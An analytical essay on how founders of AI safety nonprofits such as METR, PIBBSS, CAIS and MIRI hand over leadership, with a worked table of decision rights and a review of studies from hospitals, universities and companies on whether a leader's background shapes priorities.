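Suppose a founder has eight direct reports and spends an hour and a half a week on each, including preparation, for a total of 12 hours. Hiring for two open posts takes another six hours, funders take five, and the board, lawyers and accounts take four. In a 45-hour week, this leaves 18 hours for research, mostly in short gaps between meetings.

Some research also needs a lot of management of its own. In a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan, *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, METR founder Beth Barnes said that building good tests of AI models takes "a lot of schlep and organizing humans". A founder who hands over payroll and the budget may still spend half the week coordinating people.

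Growth makes all of this worse. METR had about 20 people when it advertised for a head of operations. It now lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff.

Larger grants bring more rules. In August 2026 METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its supporters include wealthy individuals, foundations, pooled funds and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, so somebody has to check where the money comes from. The duties in METR's *Operations Lead* job advertisement include closing the books every month and running a quarterly budget process that guides spending and fundraising.

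Funders' demands explain why a founder hires managers. But a good operations lead can meet nearly all of those demands, so they don't explain why a founder would give up the top job.

Recruiting is harder to hand over. In 2025 Barnes told 80,000 Hours that hiring technical staff, rather than fundraising, had limited METR's growth, though more money would let executives spend less time fundraising. AI companies courted the same candidates with dinners and offers that expired quickly. Barnes said of competing this way, "I just really don't want to do that." A founder can have someone else organize dinners, but a senior researcher deciding between METR and an AI company will probably want to talk to the person who leads the research. Barnes also said that METR had lost fairly senior people who wanted more senior mentorship, which is a reason for a founder to spend less time on budgets and more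 with researchers.

Founders also worry about what a successor might do with the organization, such as cutting the research program they founded it to pursue. Unlike company founders, they have no shares to sell when they leave. Handing over is easier when the successor has been doing much of the work for years, as Nate Soares and Benjamin Todd both found.

### What happens to founders of companies

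In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), the management scholar Noam Wasserman followed 202 internet companies to study how founders lose or give up the top job. Founders were more likely to leave the post once the company had finished developing its product, and again after each new round of investment. Wasserman called this a paradox because founders' own success makes their departure more likely. A company with a finished product needs sales, support and finance departments that the founder may never have run, and investors who have just put in money have more power to insist on a change.

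*The Founder's Dilemma* (2008), which draws on 212 American startups, reported that half the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and that most of those who had left the role had not done so willingly.

*The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017) covers 6,130 American startups. Investors valued a company 17 to 22% lower for each level of control the founder kept (control of the board and the post of chief executive). Investors may have demanded control of the companies they expected most from, so the lower valuations don't prove that founders were holding their companies back.

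The first of these findings probably carries over best. A large grant changes a safety nonprofit's work much as an investment changes a startup's, because the organization suddenly has to hire 15 people and account for the money. But unlike investors, donors don't normally receive shares or board seats. A founder whose board consists of three sympathetic colleagues can stay as long as those colleagues are content, even if the organization is badly managed. This may be why published handovers in AI safety look voluntary, though almost any handover would look that way in an announcement.

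### The founder becomes head of research

METR began as Barnes's evaluation project inside the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Emma Abele, its chief of staff, whose background was in fluid mechanics and education, helped turn the project into an independent organization in December 2023. In April 2024 she moved from president to executive director, and Barnes became head of research.

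METR published a brief explanation when it named Emma Abele as its new executive director. It said it had been changing its leadership structure as it grew, to suit "the needs of the team and the strengths of key team members", and was now formalizing the result. PulseAugur's *METR names Emma Abele as new Executive Director* includes the opening lines of the announcement.

The new titles left Barnes in charge of research direction. An executive director normally makes the final decisions on the budget. The two had been setting strategy together, but METR did not publish who would decide if they disagreed about it.

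The main weakness of this arrangement is that a founder who becomes head of research reports, at least on paper, to a person she recruited. Outsiders may also not notice the change. Three months after METR's handover, Filan asked Barnes about its policy work, relationships with AI companies and open jobs, as well as its research. His podcast is about AI safety research, so a head of research was a natural guest. But if a founder keeps answering questions beyond research, the new executive director may take a long time to become known.

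Abele has been on leave since February 2025, about ten months after her appointment. METR's biography of her gives no reason, and METR has not published one for Barnes's return to the top job either, so the leave isn't evidence that the arrangement failed. But it does show a risk in the arrangement. When the executive director is away, the obvious replacement is the founder, who then takes back all the work she had handed over.

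Barnes was chief executive again by the time of the 2025 interview, but she has not resumed all her earlier duties. Chris Painter, the president, leads METR's dealings with governments and AI companies, according to METR's *Chris Painter*. In September 2026 he gave written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents. He has the title Abele held before her promotion, but his published duties are mostly external, unlike her largely internal ones.

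METR has also divided the internal work. METR's *Rajiv Dattani* page describes a former COO, previously a McKinsey partner, who oversaw operations and led partnerships with AI companies, other evaluators and funders. METR has advertised for a director of operations to advise Barnes on strategy and daily decisions, run performance management, and manage about five people in areas such as law, finance and recruiting. Research leads now do some of the research management. METR advertised for one to set a team's agenda, hire and develop its researchers, and catch problems early.

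Barnes therefore has the top title but has delegated much of the management. This arrangement may suit a founder as well as becoming head of research did, if she is willing to leave the delegated decisions to others.

When METR had about 20 people, it advertised for a *Head of Operations* who would agree priorities with the COO, the chief executive and the head of research. Four people can agree on most things quickly, but they need to know which of them decides when they disagree, and job descriptions rarely specify that.

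### Two people share the post

PIBBSS runs fellowships that bring people from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics into AI safety research. Nora Ammann co-founded it and led it from 2021 until 2024, when she left for a technical post at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. She wrote in *New Executive Team & Board* that she had not considered leaving until the head of ARIA's program on safeguarded AI encouraged her to apply.

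Two colleagues took over together. Dušan Nešić, who had led operations for about two years, stayed in charge of all operations. Lucas Teixeira, who had been research manager for a little over eight months, would lead the research. PIBBSS also set up a board of Ammann and four others.

Because there were two successors, neither had to learn the other's job, and PIBBSS didn't have to find one person who was good at both. Ammann wrote that the team had been preparing for the change for some time.

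Nešić could clearly decide about visas and Teixeira about research mentors, but some decisions involve both operations and research. If a nonprofit led this way has money for one more salary, the operations leader may want an event manager while the research leader wants an engineer. The decision is partly about the budget, which operations handles, and partly about what the research needs. If neither leader outranks the other, they have to bargain or take the dispute to the board. A founder who sits on the board and knows the work better than the other members will probably settle it, and after a few such disputes will be running the organization again from the board.

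Evidence from companies suggests that a former chief executive who stays on the board may hold back the successor. In *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair* (2012), Timothy Quigley and Donald Hambrick studied 181 changes of chief executive at high-technology companies. When the old chief executive stayed as chair, the successor made fewer strategic changes, and the company's results stayed closer to what they had been, whether good or bad. A chair has more power than one of five board members, so the effect should be weaker at a place like PIBBSS. The effect also isn't always harmful, since a board that likes the current strategy may want a successor who changes little.

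Consultants who work with nonprofits are more positive about founders who stay. Jari Tuomala, Donald Yeh and Katie Smith Milway argued in *Making Founder Successions Work* (2018) that a founder who stays involved in a suitable role can help a nonprofit through the change. The two claims are compatible, because a founder can reassure donors and staff while making it harder for the successor to drop an old program.

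PIBBSS survived Ammann's departure and grew more ambitious. Now called Principles of Intelligence, it offered a three-month London fellowship for summer 2026 with a stipend of $4,000 a month, according to *Three opportunities from Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS) with upcoming deadlines*. It also offered two-year research posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto. These programs are decent evidence that the handover did no lasting damage, but they don't show how well the two leaders shared the job. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, the pairing of two directors lasted only about seven months because one of them left.

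In early 2026 Principles of Intelligence was hiring a director for its fellowships at $90,000 to $140,000 a year. According to Columbia University's *Job Opportunity*, the director would run two fellowships a year and supervise people doing alignment research. The job falls on both sides of the division made in 2024, so an operations leader and a research leader could each reasonably claim to manage whoever holds it.

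### The founder keeps the top title

Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, co-founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and was still its executive director in June 2026. He has brought in experienced managers to work under him.

Josué Estrada joined CAIS as COO in October 2025. He had been COO of Salesforce's charitable arm and then of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a large philanthropic organization. At CAIS he was responsible for organizational strategy, operations and a new effort to raise money from institutions and wealthy individuals, according to CAIS's *Josué Estrada Joins Center for AI Safety as Chief Operating Officer*. Hendrycks pointed to Estrada's record of building operational teams.

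In June 2026, CAIS (2026) announced that Devin Kim would fill the new post of president. Kim had led work on research infrastructure at the AI company xAI, so he came from engineering rather than operations. He was to lead the research mission, organizational strategy and CAIS's growing contacts with policymakers and national security officials. CAIS also set up a Washington institute on AI and national security, with its own executive director and COO.

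Phil Lau joined later that month as vice president of operations, in charge of the operations and program teams. He had been head of operations for a research and development group at Google and COO of a design agency. In CAIS's *Center for AI Safety Names Former Google Executive Phil Lau Vice President of Operations* (2026), Kim rather than Hendrycks welcomed him, which may mean that Lau reports to Kim. The announcement doesn't mention Estrada, whose duties overlapped with Lau's. Lau may have joined under him or taken over part of his job.

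CAIS divided the work very differently from METR in 2024. Barnes gave up the top title at METR but kept the research. Hendrycks remained executive director of CAIS, and the published description of Kim's job as president includes leading the research mission. Hendrycks has therefore formally delegated more of the research than Barnes did, though he may still choose the main projects himself, since Kim reports to him and he can overrule her decisions.

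According to the published duties, Lau manages operations and programs, and Estrada was to build up fundraising. Responsibility for strategy is least clear, because it appeared in both Estrada's job and Kim's, while Hendrycks remained above them. None of the published duties covers who divides the budget.

The easiest arrangement for a founder to accept and to reverse is to stay chief executive and hire senior managers. Funders don't have to get used to a new leader, and a manager who doesn't work out can leave without a search for a chief executive. The arrangement tends to fail when the founder keeps changing decisions that a manager thought were final. If a president promises a partner a report by March and the founder moves two of the report's three researchers to other work, the partner and the staff will take their next requests straight to the founder. The founder soon has as many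 meetings as before, while the organization is also paying several senior salaries.

### A first chief executive beside a research director

The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive in September 2026. No founder stepped aside for her, and the board placed her alongside the existing research director, Lewis Hammond. Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the board, said it was time to "accelerate and scale" the foundation's work and named Hammond as part of the team Goebelbecker would work with.

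Fernández Ashman reports that she previously helped launch a cybersecurity program worth more than $100 million in New York City. She also co-founded and chaired a nonprofit that helps people find careers in the social sector, so she knows both the founder's role and the board's.

The announcement puts Hammond in charge of research, at least by title, and Goebelbecker in charge of the foundation's growth. A chief executive normally controls hiring and the budget. The foundation has not said publicly whether Hammond can refuse a research project that Goebelbecker wants to fund, or whether he reports directly to the board.

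The start is easier than at METR because nobody had to give up the title of chief executive, but somebody was already making a chief executive's decisions before October 2026. If a research director has been approving grants and choosing staff, he loses those powers to the new chief executive even though he keeps his title. He also knows the field's researchers, who will keep writing to him. A newcomer can end up managing the budget and the employment contracts while others make all the interesting decisions.

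### A worked division of decision rights for 30 people

All of these arrangements must settle who decides when two people in them disagree. An invented research nonprofit illustrates one possible answer. It has 30 staff: a chief executive, a research director, 18 researchers and engineers in three areas, four people in policy and communications, and six in operations. It spends $9 million a year, $6 million of it on research. Ines, the founder, is now research director. She reports to Colin, the former COO, who is now chief executive.

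| Decision | Who decides | Whom they consult first | When the board steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget, including research's share | Colin proposes it | Ines and the head of operations | Always, to approve it |
| Opening or closing a research area, or moving more than three researchers between areas within a year | Colin | Ines, who answers in writing | If Ines objects in writing |
| Projects and methods within an area | Ines | Team leads | Never |
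| Hiring a researcher for a budgeted post | Ines | Colin, if the pay is outside the normal scale | Never |
| Dismissing a researcher | Colin | Ines and a lawyer | Only if there is a serious legal risk |
| Hiring and dismissing other staff | Colin | The person's manager | Only for the most senior posts |
| Accepting a grant that commits researchers' time | Colin and Ines, who must both agree | The head of operations, on the full cost | If it is above $2 million |
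| Publishing results | Ines | Colin, on confidentiality and legal risk | If Colin wants a delay of more than 30 days |
| Replacing the research director | Colin | Outside researchers | Always, to consent |

The line between strategy and research direction is the hardest to draw. If Ines could move researchers freely, she could close a research area by moving everyone out of it, and Colin would learn of the change in strategy only when a funder complained. But she couldn't really direct research if she needed permission for every move. The limit of three people out of 18 is arbitrary, but both of them can easily check it. It covers a whole year so that she can't move three people in January and three more in March.

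Decisions about money work in a similar way. Suppose that in July, with half the financial year left, Ines wants to spend an extra $150,000 on computing. She has an unfilled research post that would cost $300,000 a year. Leaving it empty until January saves $150,000, so she can move that money to computing herself. If she wants both the computing and the new researcher, she has to ask Colin, because the extra money would have to come from another team or from the reserve.

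Colin and Ines must both approve a grant because either can make it fail. A funder might offer $1.5 million over two years for a study that Ines considers shallow. If Colin could accept alone, he would be promising work that her researchers might do badly. But if the organization is short of money, Colin can respond to a veto by proposing a smaller research budget to the board, so Ines may decide that a shallow study is better than losing three people.

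The board has to be careful with Ines's veto and her right to object. If she objects in writing to every change, the board will be making Colin's decisions for him, and he'll be a COO again. Two objections in a year might be healthy, but if there are ten, the board has to choose between Ines and Colin, and it should do so openly.

Ines should also give up any seat on the board. Otherwise she would report to Colin while voting on his pay. If donors would react badly to her leaving the board, she can stay as a non-voting member and leave the room when the board discusses Colin. The disadvantage is that the board loses its best-informed member, so it needs someone else who can follow the research.

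People can still bypass the table. If Colin refuses a researcher a raise, the researcher may mention it to Ines over lunch. If she offers to talk to Colin, the staff will learn that they can appeal his refusals to her. She has to say that the decision is Colin's, even when she thinks he is wrong, and argue with him in private.

After six months, a board member could ask Colin and Ines separately to list the last ten decisions they disagreed about and who made each one. If Colin's list shows Ines choosing the new office manager, she hasn't handed over hiring. If the lists don't match, they have misunderstood the division of responsibilities and should go through it again.

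None of this is worth doing with eight staff, who can settle most things in a weekly meeting. With 30 staff, the board should also decide in advance what happens if Colin goes on leave. The head of operations could sign contracts below $50,000 and keep the approved budget running while the board takes up to a month to name an interim chief executive. Without a plan, the job would go back to Ines by default, and the researchers would lose their director.

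## Whether a leader's background changes priorities: evidence from hospitals, universities and companies

Whoever controls a nonprofit's budget can change what it works on, for instance by closing a research area or hiring more policy staff. AI safety has too few chief executives to show whether people from operations use this power differently from researchers. Hospitals, universities and large companies have many more, and scholars have studied their leaders' backgrounds for decades. But many of these studies measure how well an organization performed rather than what it chose to do.

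### Why a career might shape priorities

Much of this research starts from upper-echelons theory. In *Upper Echelons* (1984), Hambrick and Mason argued that senior managers' backgrounds partly predict an organization's strategy and results. *Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026), a review of later work, offers a possible explanation, which is that managers look at only part of what is going on around them, notice only part of what they look at, and interpret what they notice based on their experience.

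A chief executive might receive a letter from the auditor, a draft paper with a surprising result and a researcher's resignation on the same Monday. One with a background in operations may read the letter closely, skim the paper and assume the researcher left over pay. One with a background in research may spend the morning on the paper, leave the letter until Friday and worry that the resignation means the research has stalled.

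Scholars who use the theory distinguish output functions, such as marketing and research and development (R&D), from throughput functions, such as production and accounting. They expect people from output functions to favor innovation and growth, and people from throughput functions to favor efficiency. Running a nonprofit's finances and internal systems is throughput work. On this view, a chief executive with this background who received an unexpected $1 million would be inclined to add to the reserve, hire a second accountant or get more out of existing programs, while one with a research background would be more inclined to start a new line of research.

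This prediction doesn't cover every leader who comes from an operations, chief-of-staff or program role. Program staff who recruit participants and look for partner organizations do work closer to marketing, and a chief of staff who works on everything the leader does fits neither category. Even an operations manager may have spent most of the past three years on growth, hiring 30 people and finding office space for them.

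Length of service also makes it hard to isolate the effect of a leader's background. According to Bekos and Chari, chief executives who are new to an organization tend to change its strategy more, while those with long service tend to resist change. A COO promoted after seven years might leave the strategy alone because of her background in operations or because she helped to write it, so the fair comparison is with a researcher promoted after seven years at a similar organization. Studies of performance have the same problem. Gbedjemaiho, Kluppel and Anand (2022) cite research in which companies that hired their chief executives from outside were less innovative and got less from their R&D. A comparison of promoted COOs with researchers hired from elsewhere would therefore partly measure the difference between insiders and outsiders.

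The job can also change a leader's priorities. Jensen, a management scholar at the University of Michigan, distinguishes between preferences that come from a person's background and those that come from their position. A former researcher who has to meet payroll every month may soon care about financial reserves as much as an accountant does.

### Whether managers notice different problems

The classic test of whether careers affect what people notice is a 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon. They had 23 middle managers read a long description of a steel company and name the problem its new president should deal with first. *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter in a book on decision-making, reports that five of the six sales managers (83%) put sales first, compared with five of the other 17 (29%). If two fewer sales managers had put sales first, the gap would have been 50% against 29%.

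Thirty years later, Walsh's *Selectivity and selective perception* extended the experiment. Walsh recorded managers' whole work histories and beliefs, gave them a loosely defined problem, and used three measures of how they handled the information. The managers were not the narrow thinkers that other scholars had come to expect.

Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated both studies and traced their conflicting results to the instructions. Managers took a broader view when the experimenters encouraged them to identify more problems. The links between managers' areas of experience and what they noticed were mostly negative, so a career may do more to make managers overlook some problems than to help them notice others.

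Experiments with a written case may also be a poor guide to how people do their own jobs. Waller, Huber and Glick (1995), in *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, studied top executives in the field and found that experience in a particular function had no effect on which changes they noticed outside their organizations.

Beyer and colleagues' work is the most useful for a board. If a board member asks a new chief executive from operations to name the nonprofit's biggest problem, the answer may well be hiring. A weak research agenda is more likely to come up if the board member asks for the six biggest. Most budgets take several meetings and involve several teams, so a leader's first answer probably matters less than Dearborn and Simon's result suggests.

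### Three explanations for the same pattern

Suppose a nonprofit promotes its COO in January, and by December its policy work has grown from 20% to 40% of spending. The new chief executive may have wanted more policy work and moved the money (influence). Or the board may have decided on the change the previous autumn and chosen her because she could hire a policy team quickly (matching). It may also be that the nonprofit's reputation in Washington was growing anyway and had drawn an ambitious COO who would otherwise have worked elsewhere (attraction).

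A funder can produce the same pattern even if the board decides little. If a foundation offers $2 million for policy work on the condition that an experienced manager runs the organization, the money explains both the new leader and the new priorities.

Researchers can compare leaders in several ways, and some of these are much better than others at separating influence from matching and attraction.

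| What researchers compare | Can it rule out attraction? | Can it rule out matching? |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with different kinds of leader, at one date | No | No |
| Leaders' backgrounds with how their organizations change over later years | Partly, if the organizations were on similar paths before | No |
| The same person's record at two organizations | Partly, because it separates the person from each organization | No, because the second board may have wanted more of what the person did at the first |
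| Organizations before and after a leader dies or leaves for some other reason unrelated to strategy | Mostly | Partly, because the timing is accidental but the board still chooses the successor |
| Organizations that choose between two finalists at random | Yes | Yes |

Boards are unlikely to choose chief executives at random, so accidental departures are about the best evidence researchers can get.

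### Hospitals run by physicians

In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, Goodall (2011) compared hospitals at a single point in time. She took the top 100 American hospitals in each of three specialties from a 2009 magazine ranking and checked whether their chief executives had medical degrees. Physicians ran only 235 of about 6,500 American hospitals at the time, but they ran 51 of the top 100 for cancer, 37 for heart care and 34 for digestive disorders.

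Hospitals with a physician in charge scored 8 to 9 points higher on the ranking's 100-point scale, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Among cancer hospitals, those led by physicians averaged about 32 and the others about 24. Scores varied far more among the physician-led cancer hospitals, so a few famous ones might have raised the average. Goodall repeated the analysis with ranks instead of scores, and again without hospitals that appeared in more than one specialty. Physician-led hospitals still did better both times, and the number of beds didn't explain the difference.

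Goodall acknowledges that the whole pattern could still come from prestigious hospitals attracting physician leaders. Doctors who are also good managers are probably scarce, and wealthy, prestigious hospitals can outbid others for them. She finds it telling that the hospitals with the widest choice of candidates so often chose physicians. This is fair evidence of what their boards believed, but the boards may have been wrong. Part of each hospital's score also came from a survey of physicians about hospitals' reputations, and physicians may think better of a hospital that a well-known colleague runs.

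The scores measure mortality, staffing, safety and reputation. Even if physicians do run better hospitals, the scores don't show whether physicians spend less on new buildings or more on research than professional managers do.

### Universities run by highly cited scholars

Goodall's study of universities, *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009), had a better design because she could look at what happened after a leader took office. She collected the lifetime citations of 157 heads of 55 British research universities. She adjusted the counts for discipline, since a leading molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a leading social scientist. She also counted how many departments at each university got the highest grades in national research assessments in 1992, 1996 and 2001.

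Universities whose heads were more highly cited in the early 1990s gained more top-graded departments over the next nine years. A ten-point higher score on an adjusted citation scale was associated with a gain of about 2.4 departments. Ten points is a big difference, more than the gap between the heads of the ten universities that improved most, who averaged 9.6 points, and the heads of the ten that improved least, who averaged 3.1.

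The result is less consistent over shorter periods. More highly cited heads were associated with clear gains between 1992 and 1996, but not between 1996 and 2001. Goodall suggests that a leader may need more than five years to change a university, but that doesn't explain the gains in the earlier four-year period.

Goodall also tested for attraction by checking whether universities that did well in 1992 had more highly cited heads in 2001, and found no clear relationship. Matching is harder to rule out. A university council that has decided to invest in research will probably look for a distinguished scholar, and will also give that scholar money for new professors. She allowed for each university's income, but not for plans its council had already made.

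In interviews, 26 heads of British and American universities explained why a scholar might do better in the job. They said that academics find a scholar more credible, and that scholars understand a university's main work and set a higher standard for others. They also said that appointing a scholar signals that research matters. Several British heads said they took a direct part in hiring. A leader's background could plausibly have an effect this way, because someone who can recognize excellent research will probably hire more people who do it.

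Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, found something similar on a smaller scale. They followed 169 heads of 58 American economics departments between 1995 and 2010 and measured each department's share of articles in 11 selective journals. A department's later improvement was about half a standard deviation greater when its new head's best-known work had one standard deviation more citations. The number of papers the head had published made no clear difference. The benefit of extra citations shrank as citations rose and seemed to disappear at about 9,100, though only ten heads had more than that.

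They caution that their method can't establish causes the way a randomized trial would. For example, a dean who wants a stronger department may recruit a famous economist to lead it and promise four new posts. The new professors' articles would then count as improvement under the economist, even if any other department head could have hired the same people.

Both university studies compare leaders by how often their work is cited, rather than comparing researchers with administrators. Even a rarely cited historian has written papers, sat on hiring committees and taught, so a university led by one is a poor stand-in for a university led by its former finance director.

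There is also evidence that management skill matters. Goodall and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which McCormack, Propper and Smith interviewed 248 department heads at British universities. Departments with better management practices did better in research and teaching, and management inside the department mattered more than management in the central human resources office. If safety nonprofits are similar, a leader from an operations background who helps research teams set goals and deal with poor work will do more good than one who mainly improves the central systems.

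### Companies and their R&D budgets

Company accounts are more direct evidence of priorities, because they show what each company spent on R&D, acquisitions or dividends. In *CEO Characteristics and Firm R&D Spending* (2002), Barker and Mueller compared companies' R&D spending with their industry peers' spending. Chief executives' characteristics explained a significant part of the differences, even after allowing for strategy and ownership.

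Barker said that people with technical careers learn to value innovation, according to INFORMS's *Want Innovative CEO's?* (2002), an announcement from the journal's publisher. He also thought that chief executives from law, accounting, finance or administration might feel that conserving cash was right. This is very close to the prediction for leaders from operations, but Barker offered it as a conjecture. The whole pattern could also come from companies choosing chief executives who suit their plans, since a company that plans to spend heavily on R&D has a good reason to appoint an engineer. Large companies that rely on advertising are likewise more likely to appoint chief executives from marketing.

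Researchers can separate a manager's influence from a company's by following managers who change employers. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2003) tracked just over 500 senior managers who each worked for at least two large American companies, covering about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. If company A makes unusually many acquisitions while a certain manager is there, and company B starts doing the same after she joins, the pattern seems to come from her.

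After accounting for the company, the year and conditions such as company size, Bertrand and Schoar found that managers' identities explained a further 5 percentage points of the variation in R&D spending and about 11 points of the variation in acquisitions. A manager at the 75th percentile for effect on acquisitions added about 0.44 a year, and one at the 25th percentile reduced the number by about 0.49, when companies averaged about 0.7. Company profitability also varied by manager.

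Bertrand and Schoar checked the timing by treating each manager as if they had joined the second company three years early. The resemblance between the manager's two companies then nearly vanished, so most changes must have come after the manager arrived. This is evidence against the explanation that boards had already begun the changes, but boards may still have decided on them and waited for the right person to carry them out. Bertrand and Schoar didn't claim to have measured managers' causal effect. Their main method also can't cover people who rose within one organization, as most COOs who became chief executives of safety nonprofits did.

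Later work has weakened their result considerably. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to reproduce it and mostly found smaller effects. They then assigned managers at random to periods at companies where they had never worked. These made-up careers generally gave results as strong as the real ones. Managers may still have personal styles, but a real style should produce stronger results than random assignment does.

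In *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) studied how company policies changed after chief executives left for reasons such as illness or death. If every chief executive brought a personal style, policies should change more than usual whenever one replaces another, whatever the reason for the departure. They found no unusual changes after these departures, but they did find unusually large ones after other departures, especially when the company could probably choose from many candidates. They also found no sign that managers carried a style from one employer to the next.

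In their interpretation, a board that wants a change chooses someone who can make it, and the change then depends partly on that person. If nonprofit boards behave the same way, appointing a COO as chief executive is evidence of what the board already wanted, such as steadier finances or faster hiring. A researcher given the same instructions might have made much the same changes, though perhaps less competently.

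Business education is another kind of management background. Bertrand and Schoar found that chief executives with MBAs paid lower dividends and, less clearly, spent less on R&D. In *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (2022), Acemoglu, He and le Maire studied companies in the United States and Denmark that appointed managers with business degrees. Within five years, wages were about 6% lower in the American companies and 3% lower in the Danish ones than they would otherwise have been, and output, investment and employment grew no faster. They also studied appointments that followed an earlier manager's death or retirement, which makes this some of the better evidence that training changes what a leader does.

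This evidence still concerns only one decision, how much of its profit a company shares with its workers. Nonprofits have no profit to share, and few operations managers learned their work from a business degree alone. But it is a reason to look at pay, which a change of leader might affect before it affects the research agenda.

### How much of this applies to a safety nonprofit

A university department is probably the closest match to an AI safety nonprofit. Experts do most of the work, they respect other experts, and a poor hire can set the work back by years. But a department head usually serves for a few years among colleagues with permanent jobs, while a nonprofit's chief executive can often close a team within months. Academics also agree fairly well on which journals matter. A safety nonprofit's best work may be a confidential report to a government or a test an AI company runs before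 releasing a model, and neither will earn many citations. A highly cited leader may be very good at improving research but no better than a former COO at choosing between research and a policy campaign.

Hospitals are much less similar to AI safety nonprofits, mainly because patients live or die within weeks and hospitals count the deaths. A hospital chief executive, whether a physician or an accountant, can learn from those figures that a decision about heart surgery was bad. The chief executive of a safety nonprofit may wait years for a comparable sign, and may never get one. Background could therefore matter more in AI safety, since there is little to correct a leader's instincts. Repeating Goodall's studies there would also require first agreeing on a measure of success.

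Companies differ from AI safety nonprofits in size as well as purpose. Bertrand and Schoar note that one person might have more influence in a small organization, where senior managers take part in daily work. In a nonprofit of 30 people, the chief executive may discuss every project in person. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, give a theoretical reason to expect a leader's background to have strong effects in such a nonprofit. In their model, managers have limited attention and tend to spend it on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions when the environment is complex. AI policy and research are complex, but this is a mathematical model and not a finding about nonprofits.

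A leader's influence also depends on how much freedom they have. Quigley and Hambrick (2015) cite studies in which chief executives made much more difference in the United States than in Japan, and more in fast-growing industries than in slow-growing ones. An AI safety nonprofit is growing quickly in an unsettled field, which should give its leader plenty of freedom. But it may also depend on two or three funders, who can take away much of that freedom.

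Suppose a nonprofit spends $9 million a year, $7 million of it from grants for particular projects. The chief executive can redirect at most $2 million, or 22% of spending, until those grants run out. A former COO and a former researcher with completely different priorities would therefore have very similar budgets in their first year. Their grant applications would differ sooner, because each would seek money for the work they wanted to do next. By the third year their budgets might differ a good deal, but only if funders had agreed to both sets of applications. If the main funder would pay only for policy work, the nonprofit would end up doing policy work under either leader.

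## Whether priorities have changed in safety nonprofits

MIRI is the clearest case of a safety nonprofit whose leadership passed from a researcher to someone from operations, and its work changed a great deal at about the same time. Until 2020 it was mainly a research institute. By 2026 it was publishing AI news every day and planning to advertise in cinemas. Malo Bourgon became chief executive between those years, but the researchers around him seem to have changed their minds first.

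### What people in the field expect

The usual case for people from operations is that they free researchers to do research. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one* (2026) argues that research organizations tend to be led by researchers, who struggle with operations in the first year at the expense of their research. It recommends hiring someone to build the organization around them. Its author has spent 12 years building operations at young organizations in other sectors, but is new to AI safety and asked readers for corrections.

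Zurek argues in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that a good head of operations might allow an organization to hire several more researchers. But an organization led by a researcher can get the same benefit from a good COO, so this is not a reason to put the operations person in charge.

One expert told 80,000 Hours that the field has entered its "mid-game" and that carrying out specific projects has become more urgent. This favors leaders who run programs and campaigns well, and may count against research that will probably fail. 80,000 Hours also warns that the field's aims don't fit ordinary nonprofit or startup logic. A chief executive who followed that logic might well choose a fellowship that reliably trains 50 people a year over a research project with a one-in-ten chance of working.

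MIRI is a counterexample. Bourgon had led it for more than two years when an employee replied to a critic of its 2025 fundraiser. The employee wrote that MIRI wants to stay free to try strange things that each have a small chance of success, without exhaustively justifying each one.

People expect researcher-leaders to protect research but worry that they neglect management and outreach. Reactions to MIRI's new strategy in 2024 included both concerns. One reader worried about the growing push toward policy and wanted more support for people developing their own approaches to research. Another wondered how MIRI's team could turn to policy and outreach, which might require quite different skills.

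### MIRI lost hope in its research before Bourgon took over

MIRI had changed direction several times before 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment, the problem of making such an AI pursue what people want.

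From about 2006 to 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) mostly built communities of people interested in reducing existential risk and in solving problems well. It moved to theoretical research in 2013 and to research that involved much more engineering in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its chief executive, wrote that the 2017 effort had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

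That makes five changes of direction in 20 years. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be a 39% chance of at least one within a year of any given appointment. The timing of Bourgon's promotion is therefore weak evidence that he caused the latest change.

Soares gave up on the research push in December 2020, and Bourgon began his trial as chief executive in February 2023. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans while supporting its research programs on a smaller scale. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were then more capable than some of its staff had expected, and politicians and the public took the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

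Yudkowsky had a large part in that second discovery. He gave a podcast interview in February 2023 and published an article in *TIME* in March calling for a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. In a January 2024 update (MIRI, 2024), Bourgon listed the reception of both among the reasons for the new strategy. Yudkowsky, a researcher, had therefore already tried out the strategy in public before Bourgon's appointment became official in June.

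In the update, MIRI set three objectives: to press for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI, to explain its views to a broad audience, and to continue some research. Bourgon expected policy and communications to matter more than research. He also said Soares and Yudkowsky believed humanity shouldn't be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted.

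Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, disagreed with the strategy in a note to the same update. She accepted that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater advantage over the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical researchers, and technical work on safety standards that could persuade regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. MIRI's two most senior researchers took the opposite position, although people expect researchers to favor research.

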